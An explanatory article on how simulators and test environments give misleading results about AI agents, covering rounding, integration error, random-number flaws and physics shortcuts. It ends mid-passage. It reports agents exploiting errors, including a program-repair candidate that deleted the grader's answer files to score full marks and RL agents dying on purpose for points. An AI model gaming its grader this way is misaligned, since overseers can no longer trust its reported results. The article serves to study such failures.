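# Simulator error in closed digital systems: how exact, rule-bound environments give misleading results about AI agents

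## What is a closed digital system, and what counts as simulator error?

A closed digital system is an environment in which a program fixes every state and every rule and, by design, nothing outside the program affects what happens. Examples include chess software, physics engines, proof checkers, and the sandboxes where AI systems write and test code. The program is called the simulator or the environment. It receives an agent's actions, updates a state, and returns observations and usually a score. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, now most often a neural network.

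Researchers train and test agents in such environments because a run costs little and they can restart it from the same position as often as they like. The environments also look exact. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for AI agents, contrasts software with the physical and social worlds because software's rules are "explicitly specified and mechanically verifiable" and each step either satisfies the program's semantics or does not.

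Every program satisfies its own semantics, even one with a mistake in it. Anyone who relies on a test result therefore also needs to know whether the program does what its designers intended, and whether what they intended is close enough to the thing they wanted to learn about. Simulator error is a difference between what a simulator does and what its specification or its target would do.

### A small game in four layers

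In a simple example game, an agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid collecting coins worth one point each. Whenever it takes a coin, another appears on a random square, and the game ends after 2,000 moves. The state is everything the program must store to continue the game: the positions of the agent and the coin, the number of moves left, and the running total. An action is a step in one of four directions or standing still. The transition is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. An observation is the part of the state the program shows the agent, which might be only the nearby squares. The score is the total at the end. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which proposed testing standards for agents that play Atari video games, likewise defines score as the sum of all rewards in one episode (one play from start to finish).

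An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train a policy, makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely. This process depends only on the numbers the program returns, not on coins or what the designers intended.

The game has four layers. The target is what people want to learn about from the result, perhaps how well an agent gathers scattered objects. The specification is the written rules, which give the agent 2,000 moves and one point per coin. The implementation is the code that carries out those rules, including the libraries it calls, and the host machine is the processor, memory and operating system that run the code. People often use "implementation" to mean the code and the machine together. Philosophers of computing make similar distinctions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*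 bases its account of computational systems on such layers.

An error can enter between any two of them. The specification differs from the target because its coins, unlike real ones, have no weight. The code might let the player walk off the edge of the grid, against the written rules. If the rules allow half a second of thought per move, a slow computer changes the game even if the code is correct. A copy of an existing game can also differ from the original. *First return, then explore* (2020), the paper on an exploration method called Go-Explore, reports an example from the Arcade Learning Environment, the program most researchers use to run Atari games. In that program's version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player on the last life cannot advance to the next level, although the original game allows it.

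The gap between code and machine is the easiest to overlook. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, found that two builds of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, disagreed in the last binary digit at the first step, so a training run on one machine did not reproduce on another. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) showed how differences that small can grow by feeding identical starting states and actions to different releases of the same simulators. On a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, thirteen pairs of releases ended up far apart. Nobody had rewritten the physics, though a reader of the final numbers would have concluded that somebody had. The difference began as one unit in the last stored digit and grew at a constant rate, as rounding differences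 do in a chaotic system.

### Bugs, shortcuts, quirks and leaks

Four words for what goes wrong are worth keeping apart, because each names a different point of entry.

| Term | Where it enters | In the coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Between specification and implementation, by accident | One action moves the player two squares |
| Modelling shortcut | Between target and specification, on purpose | Coins weigh nothing, so carrying 300 of them costs no effort |
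| Exploitable quirk | Between target and specification, unnoticed; the code follows the rules | Coins in one corner reappear at once, so standing there beats searching |
| Leak | At the boundary that should separate the environment from everything else | The agent can read the file that lists where the next coins will appear |

In practice, people often call all four "bugs". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common simulator bugs in models of drones and communication networks. Some are bugs in the narrow sense, such as queues that do not reset between episodes and movement updates that run twice per step. The list also includes unrealistic radio models that reward physically impossible placements. Their code may correctly implement a poor description of radio, in which case debugging against the specification would not reveal the error.

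Simulator bugs can also work against the agent. *ST-BiBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models direct two-armed robots, starts every object with a particular face up, and its simulator's grasping function silently depends on that orientation. If a cube is knocked onto its side, the robot can no longer pick it up, though the change would make no difference to a real gripper. Within a given task, the fault affects all models about equally often, so comparisons between models may still be valid, but the measured success rates are too low. Other bugs affect only the recorded results. Gou and Lu report that in one mode of version 1.3 of Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, the logged statistics omitted the first reward of nearly every episode.

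*Trial without Error* (2017) reports that agents playing the Atari game *Road Runner* learn to die at a precise moment on the first level. They do this because the game then sends them back over part of that level, where they earn more points than on the harder second level. The game is following its own rules, so whether this counts as an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. The score correctly shows how many points an agent can collect in *Road Runner*, but it is misleading as a test of whether the agent plays as a competent person would.

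*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures by selection, including one about a leak. One project evolved repairs for faulty software. Its grader, the part of an environment that determines whether the agent has done the task, compared each candidate's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The grader then had nothing to compare outputs with, so it gave full marks to that candidate and the other candidates.

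Behaviour that scores well only because of a simulator error is an exploit. Exploits can arise without cunning, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep them too.

### The 256th coin

Suppose the programmer of the coin game stores the total in eight bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values, from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 gives 0 because the result needs a ninth bit, which the program doesn't store. After *n* coins, the stored total is the remainder of *n* divided by 256. A new coin is on average six or seven moves away, so a quick player can collect about 300 in 2,000 moves. A player who collects exactly 300 scores 44 and ranks below a clumsy player who collects 60 and scores 60.

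An agent trained on this game for long enough collects 255 coins and then stands still for roughly the last three hundred moves. No sequence of moves in the implemented game scores more than 255, so the agent has played that game perfectly, even though it looks lazy or badly trained to an observer. It has not played the specified game perfectly, and the score alone doesn't show which of the two games is responsible.

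A very similar error occurred with Atari games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent whose scores on *Asterix* climbed to a million and then collapsed to random values between zero and a million. The agent was playing almost perfectly, but when its score reached a million, the emulator sent a reward of minus one million and the count began again. Toromanoff and colleagues saw the same pattern in the published *Asterix* scores of two earlier agents, and pointed out that a weaker agent could end up with the higher reported score. The fault also affected *Montezuma's Revenge*, where no agent had scored high enough to trigger it before the one in *First return, then explore*. Patching the fault revealed that this agent could far exceed the human record of 1.2 million.

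The same arithmetic can make an agent's results look better than they are. If the eight-bit counter held damage instead of coins, the 256th blow would reset it to zero, and the game would record the player as unhurt. Lehman and colleagues describe a real case in which a simulated aircraft-landing system earned perfect scores by producing forces so large that the program sometimes stored them as zero.

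An error that an agent never meets does not touch its score, so it helps to define error one step at a time. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, do this for a simulated city in which an AI system manages two workers. Take the history *h* of everything so far and the agent's next action *a*. The real environment gives each possible next event *A* some probability P(*A* | *h*, *a*), and the simulator gives it a probability P̂(*A* | *h*, *a*). The error of the step is the largest gap between the two over all events:

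ε(*h*, *a*) = sup over *A* of | P(*A* | *h*, *a*) − P̂(*A* | *h*, *a*) |

An ε of 0 means that the simulator exactly matches the real environment at that point, and an ε of 1 means that the two never agree. If the coin game as specified is treated as the real environment, ε is 0 on every move up to the 255th coin. It is 1 on the move that picks up the 256th, where the specified game always shows 256 and the faulty program always shows 0. A beginner who never finds 256 coins therefore still gets an accurate score from the faulty program. Coverage is the extent to which a simulator is accurate in the situations that a given agent reaches.

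### Verification and validation

Engineers check the layers through verification, which tests whether the code follows the specification, and validation, which tests whether the specification fits the target. An eight-bit counter fails verification. Weightless coins pass verification, but whether they pass validation depends on what the game is for. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between simulators of virtual worlds, which must follow specified rules, and models of the physical world, which must also agree with observations outside the program.

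The best-known criticism of the terms "verification" and "validation" comes from earth science. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because verification means demonstrating truth, which is possible only in a closed system. Their everyday example is the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." If it rains and the speaker goes out because of a death in the family, the promise was sincere but left out a circumstance that mattered. Groundwater models are open in the same way, because they require a value for how readily water passes through the rock at every point, while measurements are sparse and made on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks.

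In their view, agreement with observation can confirm such a model to some degree but never prove it. Many different models can produce the same output, and two mistakes can cancel so that a faulty model appears correct. Inferring that a model is true because it matches observation is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They would accept the word "validation" for a program with no detectable flaws, but they object when modellers use it to claim that results show how the world really is.

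Not all modellers accept this. In a 1996 survey of ecology, Rykiel found that some authors called validation essential and others called it impossible. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006), Babuška and Oden hold that code can be verified with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the bottleneck.

Digital systems seem to escape the argument. Oreskes and colleagues grant that an algorithm inside a program may be verifiable, since the meaning of its symbols is fixed. Chess, for example, has no physical parameters like hydraulic conductivity to estimate. When the target is itself a set of written rules, it is nearly identical to its specification and there is little left to validate, though even in Go, different rule sets can produce different winners for the same game.

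A program escapes this problem only if every component is independently established and known to be correct, which few people could say of the libraries beneath an ordinary game. Errors can cancel out in code too. If the coin game counts every second coin twice and ignores the rest, the total is right to within a point, and only checking individual steps reveals the fault. Most importantly, a program does not escape the problem when its target lies outside the program. A physics engine that stands in for a robot's surroundings is as open as any groundwater model, however exact its arithmetic, and so is a software test that stands in for an engineer's job.

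A more philosophical doubt concerns the host machine. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification is impossible in principle, because a program is something in the memory of a physical computer, not a mathematical object. Paulson (2025), a verification researcher, is impatient with this argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* ("one has to wonder what he was thinking"). He notes that verification always rests on assumptions, such as unbreakable encryption, and that each must be addressed, though not necessarily by proof. In a later summary of the dispute, Fetzer (1990) asked whether proofs of correctness guarantee performance absolutely or provide only relative evidence, and held that nobody can know how a system will perform without testing it. The two men seem to disagree less in practice than the tone suggests, since a proof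 about code establishes what will happen if the machine behaves as described.

Occasionally a physical machine does not behave as its digital design predicts. Lehman and colleagues recount Adrian Thompson's experiment with a reconfigurable chip, in which an evolutionary search produced a circuit that could distinguish two frequencies. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Its performance fell when Thompson disabled elements that were not connected to the main circuit and, according to the design, should have had no effect. Because the search was shaping hardware directly, the experiment is weak evidence of how often such effects occur in ordinary software.

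### When the objective is at fault

Some results mislead even without simulator error. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and rewarded them for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like crawling. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their potential energy into speed, and some somersaulted to travel further. The simulation handled gravity and friction as intended, but the objective rewarded speed when Sims wanted locomotion. The remedy was to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

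To tell the two kinds of fault apart, we can ask whether the behaviour would still score if the simulator were completely repaired and the objective left unchanged. Under perfect physics, a tall creature would score just as well by toppling. Sims's swimmers, which gained speed from errors in the simulator's arithmetic by twitching small body parts, would lose their advantage, as would the agent that stops at 255 coins. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, listing "silently wrong code" and "badly specified rewards" as separate hazards.

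The test also reclassifies some published cases. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that placed all the atoms on a single point. They file it under badly chosen objectives, but by this test it is a simulator error. The physicists did want low energy, but their energy model was wrong about atoms in the same place. A correct model would have given that arrangement a very high energy.

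*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classifies exploits of simulator bugs as a form of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In its example, a simulated robot hooks its legs together and slides along the ground. The paper attributes this to the designer's incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics, which left the task misspecified. This grouping is reasonable for a designer who wants to know why an agent did something unwanted, since a simulator bug and a flawed reward both begin with something the designer failed to consider. The difference matters, however, to someone interpreting a score. A tall robot could also move by falling over in a real yard, but no real robot could gain the free speed that a bug provides. Rewriting the reward would also leave the bug in place for the next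 agent.

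## How can a program that follows exact rules compute wrong numbers?

Physicists write their laws in real numbers and continuous time, but a computer stores each number to a fixed count of digits and advances time in steps. Its random numbers usually come from a formula, and a graphics processor adds up long sums in whatever order is quickest. Programmers make these substitutions knowingly, and code that makes them can be free of bugs in the ordinary sense and still give wrong answers, sometimes substantially wrong.

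### Numbers with a fixed count of digits

Most programs store fractions in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, has room for 23 binary digits after the first. That gives about 8.4 million evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 2, and the same count between ½ and 1 and between 2 and 4. The computer rounds any result that falls between two of these numbers to the nearer one. Many AI systems use a coarser 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has seven binary digits after the first, so the next number above 1 is about 1.0078.

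Suppose a simulator stores positions in bfloat16 and advances in steps of 0.01 seconds. An object one metre from the origin has a velocity of 0.3 metres per second away from it, so each step should add 0.003 metres. But the next number bfloat16 can store after 1 is 1.0078. Since 1.003 is closer to 1, the program rounds it back to 1 at every step, and the object never moves. Shorter steps make this worse because each one adds even less. *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision* (Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues, 2023) describes the same stagnation in low-precision simulations of continuous systems.

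One possible remedy is stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with the odds set so that the average is correct. The program would round 1.003 up to 1.0078 about 38 per cent of the time. The object would then move in jerks, but at roughly the right speed over a long run.

Rounding matters most when the errors all point the same way, as they did for the stuck object. If a program makes *n* unrelated errors of typical size *u*, as often upward as downward, most of them cancel and the total grows like *u*√*n*. If they all point the same way, the total grows like *un*. After a million steps, the totals are about a thousand *u* and a million *u* respectively. Averaging over more steps or more runs shrinks unrelated errors relative to the result, but it doesn't reduce errors that all point the same way.

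### Steps in time

The error from jumping through time is easiest to work out for a weight on a frictionless spring. Let *x* be its position and *v* its velocity. The spring pulls it back with acceleration −ω²*x*, where a larger ω means faster swinging. The explicit Euler method, the simplest way to simulate this, pretends that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step of length *h*:

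new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

The energy per unit of mass is *E* = ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²), and in a real frictionless spring it never changes. Putting the new values into that formula gives

new *E* = ½[(*v* − *h*ω²*x*)² + ω²(*x* + *hv*)²]

Multiplying out the squares produces the terms −2*h*ω²*xv* and +2*h*ω²*xv*, which cancel. What remains is

new *E* = ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²)(1 + *h*²ω²) = (1 + *h*²ω²)*E*

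Since *h*²ω² is never negative, the method adds energy at every step, wherever the weight is, and never removes it.

The error grows faster when the motion is faster. With *h* = 0.01 seconds, the program takes a hundred steps per second. For ω = 1, each step multiplies the energy by 1.0001, which gives a factor of about 1.01 over one second. For ω = 10, the factor is 1.01 per step and about 2.7 per second. For ω = 100, the energy doubles at every step and grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a second. Halving the step for ω = 10 only reduces the factor per second from 2.7 to about 1.65. Computing the new velocity first and using it to update the position works better and requires no extra computation. The energy then wobbles slightly but does not build up, provided *h*ω stays below 2.

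Karl Sims's simulator used the simple Euler method at first. As Lehman and colleagues recount, it worked well for ordinary movements, but errors accumulated in faster ones, and his twitching swimmers exploited those errors. The exact factors for a frictionless spring don't apply to a creature with muscles in water that resists it, but the dependence on ω² explains why twitching worked. A limb that paddles at ω = 1 gains about one per cent more energy a second, which drag would easily remove. A limb that oscillates ten times as fast gains energy at a hundred times the rate, and small parts are the easiest to shake quickly.

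When Sims selected creatures for jumping, he found a cruder fault, an ordinary bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air. A smaller time step would not necessarily have removed the bug.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that set its own step length to save computing time. It used shorter steps for bodies with more cells, on the rule of thumb that they were less stable. Selection then produced robots with only a few cells, which were simulated with the longest steps. During one long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected any contact, and the program then corrected the overlap with an upward force. This force gave the robots energy they had not supplied, and they used it to vibrate quickly across the ground.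 The robots had in effect raised *h*, whereas Sims's swimmers had raised ω. Cheney's team responded by setting a larger minimum body size, increasing the damping on contact and changing the step calculation.

Robert Feldt's 1997 work produced the aircraft-landing system that earned perfect scores through overflow. He was evolving control software for the gear that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck. The plane hooks a cable, and the software sets the pressure on two drums attached to it. Feldt expected a long search, but almost at once he had nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulated physics. The calculation of the force at the moment the hook caught the cable had overflowed and given zero, which meant no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Standard floating-point arithmetic turns an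 overflow into infinity, which would have been easier to notice, so the force presumably passed through an integer somewhere in the calculation.

### Wrong averages with no agent present

In all these cases selection favoured the errors. A simulation can go just as wrong when nothing is searching.

Chaotic systems give the clearest examples. Tiny differences grow exponentially in them, so modellers don't expect a computer to follow one exact path for long. They rely on averages instead, hoping that rounding errors will alter individual paths without changing the statistics.

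The doubling map is a chaotic system simple enough to check by hand. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so 0.75 becomes 0.5 and then 0. In binary, doubling shifts every digit one place to the left. Almost every real number has endless binary digits, so its values keep changing and, over time, spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an average of ½. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, and zeros replace them as they shift out, so the value reaches 0 and stays there. Each doubling is exact, and the program rounds only when it stores the starting value. Li (2004) showed in *When Chaos Meets Computers* that every stored starting value ends this way, both here and in the related tent map.

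In *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019) replaced the 2 with other factors, written β, to test whether the error was peculiar to multiplying by two on a binary machine. Mathematicians know the correct long-run averages for these maps exactly. There are only about a billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, so every computed path must eventually repeat. The team found all the loops and worked out what share of starting values leads into each. From this they calculated the averages that an infinitely long simulation with infinitely many starting points would produce.

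The simulation failed completely when β was an even integer, including 2. Odd integers gave nearly correct results, although the errors were about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would suggest. Fractions gave results that looked plausible but were wrong by up to 2.5 per cent for β = 5/4, 7.5 per cent for 3/2 and 14 per cent for 4/3. At β = 3/2, the true system has loops of every length from three steps upward, but the computed one had only ten loops, the longest of which was 11,050 steps.

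Defenders of such simulations often appeal to the shadowing lemma, by which, for a certain class of chaotic systems, some true path stays close to the computed one. Boghosian and colleagues answer that this true path may be highly untypical. In the doubling map, for example, a computed path that ends at zero is a true path, but almost no real starting value leads to zero.

They also held that using more digits would not help. In Physics World's *Computational ‘pathology’ could hamper climate and fusion simulations*, Coveney said, "Even quadruple precision wouldn't make any difference." Li, who was not involved in the work, called it "interesting but not surprising".

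The claim about precision has not held up well. Klöwer and colleagues, now including Coveney, repeated the calculation in several number formats and found that for every β from 1 up to, but not including, 2, higher precision brought the computed distribution closer to the true one. By their account, higher precision fails to help only when β is 2 or another even number. A rule of thumb in *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) suggests why higher precision helps. The longest loop grows roughly as the square root of the number of available values. This gives about 33,000 steps for single precision, the same order of magnitude as many of the loops Boghosian's team found, and about two billion for 64-bit double precision.

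Adding variables also lengthens the loops. In a toy weather model run with 16-bit numbers, the longest loop that Klöwer and colleagues found grew from 6,756 steps with four variables to nearly 33 billion with nine. A physics engine that tracks hundreds of quantities is therefore unlikely to fall into a short loop, but this does not guarantee that its averages are close to the true ones.

In later work, *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) followed four maps at every precision from 1 to 24 binary digits. For the logistic map, which turns *x* into 4*x*(1 − *x*), they measured how far the computed values would have to move, on average, to match the true distribution. In single precision (24 binary digits), this discrepancy fell to about 0.0005 after 95 steps, then rose towards a limit of about 0.097, roughly two hundred times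 larger. It rose because rounding merges paths that should separate, and merged paths never separate again. After 100 steps, fewer than a million of the original billion values were still reachable. Adding a digit did not always reduce the limiting error, which was about 0.016 with 23 digits and 0.097 with 24.

A longer run can give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. The starting point can also permanently affect the result, because different starts fall into different loops and further averaging never mixes them. Contrary to the usual advice, many short runs from varied starts may work better than one long run. These systems are one-dimensional maps, however, and Ah-Weng and Coveney acknowledge that low precision has worked well in weather and climate models, perhaps because those models have so many variables.

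### Random numbers with a pattern

Games use pseudorandom numbers to shuffle cards, and physics simulations use them to move particles. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed. The last step, turning random bits into a fraction between 0 and 1, can introduce an error. Klöwer and colleagues point out that the usual method in single precision yields only about 8.4 million different fractions, all multiples of 1/8.4 million. If a designer wants an accident to happen once in a hundred million moves, the program might trigger it whenever the fraction is below 0.00000001. Only an exact zero is that small, and zero comes up about once in 8.4 million draws, so the accident happens about twelve times as often as intended.

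A more famous failure involved the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The two-dimensional version has an exact solution, and physicists also simulate it by Monte Carlo, sampling arrangements at random and averaging over them. The Wolff algorithm speeds this up near the critical temperature, where simpler methods are slow. It picks a magnet, uses successive random draws to add aligned neighbours to a growing cluster, and flips the whole cluster.

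In *Monte Carlo simulations*, Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992) ran the Wolff algorithm with several random number generators and compared the results with the exact answer. Two reputable generators, the shift register R250 and a subtract-with-carry method, gave significantly wrong answers. According to Europhysics News (1993), an older generator with known defects gave correct ones. The error was systematic, so a longer run would only have narrowed the error bars around a wrong value.

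R250 makes each new number by combining, bit by bit, the numbers 103 and 250 places earlier. The new number is below one half if those two have the same leading bit, and one half or more otherwise. A test that checks numbers singly or in pairs would not detect this dependence. The Wolff algorithm uses the numbers in long chains, where a dependence among three of them can plausibly affect how large a cluster grows.

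The explanation took some time to settle. Ferrenberg and colleagues suspected correlations among the leading bits. A reply, *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, reported bit-level tests of R250 that found no such correlations, though it did not dispute the wrong answers. Coddington's *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation* (1993) extended the comparison to more generators and to three algorithms. Much later, according to Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators*, Stephan Mertens and Heiko Bauke offered a mathematical explanation of why subtract-with-borrow generators fail. Ferrenberg's team concluded in 1992 that a generator's performance on other tests does not guarantee that it will work in a new algorithm, and in practice that still seems right to me.

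### Sums in a different order

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is small enough to be rounded away. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which their partial results are combined can change with how the threads are scheduled.

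Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, measured the consequences in seven robot simulators. A steel ball rolled down a slope into a stack of 27 two-centimetre wooden cubes. The team fixed every random seed, started 16 parallel copies identically and repeated the whole run ten times. They also built a physical version of the experiment. The table gives the average distance the cubes would have to move for one outcome to match another.

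| Simulator | Between copies in one run (cm) | Between runs (cm) | From the physical experiment (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.78 |
| MJX | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.97 |
| Isaac Lab | 4.21 | 0.00 | 5.40 |
| ManiSkill | 4.76 | 0.00 | 2.52 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 0.00 | 1.39 | 3.38 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.55 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| Madrona | 32.53 | 11.47 | 211.60 |

Running ManiSkill twice would have shown no difference, even though its supposedly identical copies ended up more than two cube widths apart. Repeatability doesn't indicate accuracy either, since Genesis repeated its results perfectly but was further from the real cubes than ManiSkill was. Madrona's enormous gap had a different cause, which was that its cubes met too little friction and kept sliding. These results come from one collision on one graphics card, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

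Simulations of soft objects can diverge even further. *PhysLDM* (Zhang, Xu and Pan, 2026) reports that five runs of one scene from byte-identical inputs left matching points up to 442 millimetres apart. Of 300 scenes run twice, 23.7 per cent ended with differences of more than one per cent of the object's size. In one scene, a soft key dropped on the ground toppled in different directions in the two runs. A neural network trained to predict a single outcome gave a blend of the two that matched neither. Many runs would give a good estimate of how often the key falls each way, but averaging its final positions would give a position the key cannot occupy.

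The same arithmetic affects tests of language models, where the sums that vary are inside the agent. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on mathematics and programming problems under twelve combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), which should produce the same answer every time. But at one point in an answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent under one set-up, while under another "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. The model therefore chose a different word, which can change the rest of the answer.

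For one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups in bfloat16, and zero in single precision. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer changes the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point, even though more than 90 per cent of the answers diverged at some point. Most of those differences evidently cancelled out. Random sampling with repeated attempts also reduced the variation. On the competition, the standard deviation across set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem to 0.4 with 64.

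Chance inside the chip need not cause much of this variation. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) notes that additions done in no fixed order, which cause run-to-run differences, are uncommon when modern language models generate text. Results usually vary because a server groups each request with others that have arrived, and the size of the group changes how the program divides its sums. Results can also differ between generations of hardware. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the matrix units on Nvidia cards cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, in ways that vary by generation and that the manufacturer does not document. Errors from cutting off digits are always towards zero, so they are less likely to cancel.

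Arithmetic does not explain every unstable score. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. They scored each result by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Retraining finished programs from scratch reproduced their scores to within about 0.0002, so numerical noise in retraining was about fifty times smaller than the spread between runs. The rest of the spread arose while the agents worked. They used hosted models whose software and load could change at any time, so the effect of a rounding difference in an early token would be hard to distinguish from other causes.

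## What do modelling shortcuts change, and do results survive a different simulator?

A floor holds up a box because atoms that come very close repel each other, and friction occurs when microscopic bumps on two surfaces stick, bend and interlock. No computer can follow those processes for something the size of a robot, as Beker, Geist and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026). Physics engines reproduce only the effects, by keeping objects from passing through each other and making sliding use up energy. An engine would therefore differ from the real world even if its arithmetic were perfect.

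Even the reduced problem takes a lot of computing time. *Rapidly computable viscous friction and no-slip rigid contact models* (2015) cites a robotics competition simulation in which contact took up to 90 per cent of the computing time. One standard method for contact with friction can take exponentially long in the worst case. Reinforcement learning may call a simulator billions of times, so designers simplify further.

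### Three laws for a box on a floor

In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) checked whether the contact models in common physics engines obey three laws. Under the Signorini condition, a floor can push a box but not pull it, and can push only while the two touch. Under Coulomb's law, friction cannot exceed the push multiplied by a friction coefficient, μ. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction on a sliding box acts in the permitted direction that removes energy fastest, which is directly opposite to the box's motion.

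These laws are hard to solve together. Calculating the forces requires knowing whether the box will stick, slide or lift off, but the forces determine which of those happens. With many contacts, each force also affects the others. Most engines therefore relax at least one law.

| Contact model | Engines that use it | What it relaxes | What a sliding box does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | Coulomb's law and maximum dissipation | Drifts sideways |
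| Cone | MuJoCo, Drake | The Signorini condition | Hovers or bounces |
| RaiSim's own | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Loses energy too slowly |

The sideways drift comes from simplifying the limit on friction. Real friction has the same limit in every direction, so the permitted forces fill a circle. Replacing the circle with a square drawn around it makes computation much easier, but allows about 41 per cent more friction along the square's diagonals. The force that removes the most energy then nearly always lies at a corner, so friction acts at 45 degrees to the square's sides instead of directly against the motion. In a test by Le Lidec and colleagues, a cube launched straight ahead veered off course.

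MuJoCo and Drake keep the circle, but in their model a sliding contact can carry force only while the surfaces separate at a speed of

*c*ₙ = μ*c*ₜ

where *c*ₜ is the sliding speed. The correct value of *c*ₙ is zero. The result is that a sliding box floats at a height of μ*c*ₜ multiplied by the time step. With μ = 0.4 and a speed of one metre per second, a step of one millisecond gives a gap of 0.4 millimetres, and a step of ten milliseconds gives four millimetres. The gap closes when the box stops.

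MuJoCo also makes every contact slightly soft, which gives the equations for contact forces a single answer. If a four-legged table were perfectly rigid, many combinations of forces on its legs would hold it up equally well. Real legs deform, and this determines how they share the load. Le Lidec and colleagues object that the amount of softness in MuJoCo has no physical justification and serves only to make the calculation easier. The softness also weakens dry friction, which should hold a resting object completely still. Beker and colleagues list creep among the artefacts of such approximations, so a mug on a slightly tilted tray may slide slowly downhill.

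Other solvers produce spurious forces. Several engines use solvers that adjust one contact at a time, repeating the process until the values stop changing. For a cube at rest, this left friction forces that pulled the cube's corners in opposite directions. The forces cancel, so the cube correctly stays still, but a simulated pressure sensor in a robot's foot would detect them. When a one-tonne cube stood on a one-gram cube, the same solvers ran out of iterations and the motion became unrealistic.

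Simulated objects also sink into each other between time steps. A common remedy is to push them apart more strongly the deeper they overlap, similar to the correction that Cheney's soft robots exploited. Even a perfect contact law would depend on the program that locates the contact points. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for locating them, none of which was right in every test.

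How much these shortcuts matter depends on what the robot does. Le Lidec and colleagues ran one walking controller for a small four-legged robot under the different contact models. On flat ground with good grip (μ = 0.9), the robot's speed was almost the same under all of them, because its feet mostly stuck where they landed. On bumpy, slippery ground (μ = 0.3), the speeds soon diverged. A developer who tested only on flat ground would conclude that the choice of engine didn't matter.

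They compared results with the full set of three laws rather than with a physical robot, so the experiment measures how much the models disagree with each other but not how far they are from reality. They also say that roboticists still debate whether the hovering does any practical harm. Some newer engines avoid it anyway. *Kamino* (2026), a simulator that runs on graphics processors, adds a term proportional to the sliding speed so that friction no longer lifts a sliding object off the ground.

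### A good model outside its range

A search for extreme values is much more likely to reach the conditions where a shortcut fails than a walking robot, which may never reach them. Lehman and colleagues recount a search that piled every carbon atom onto one point, even though it was using a well-tested energy model supplied by physicists.

The Buckingham potential, a textbook formula for the energy of two atoms at distance *r*, shows how a respectable model can contain such a hole:

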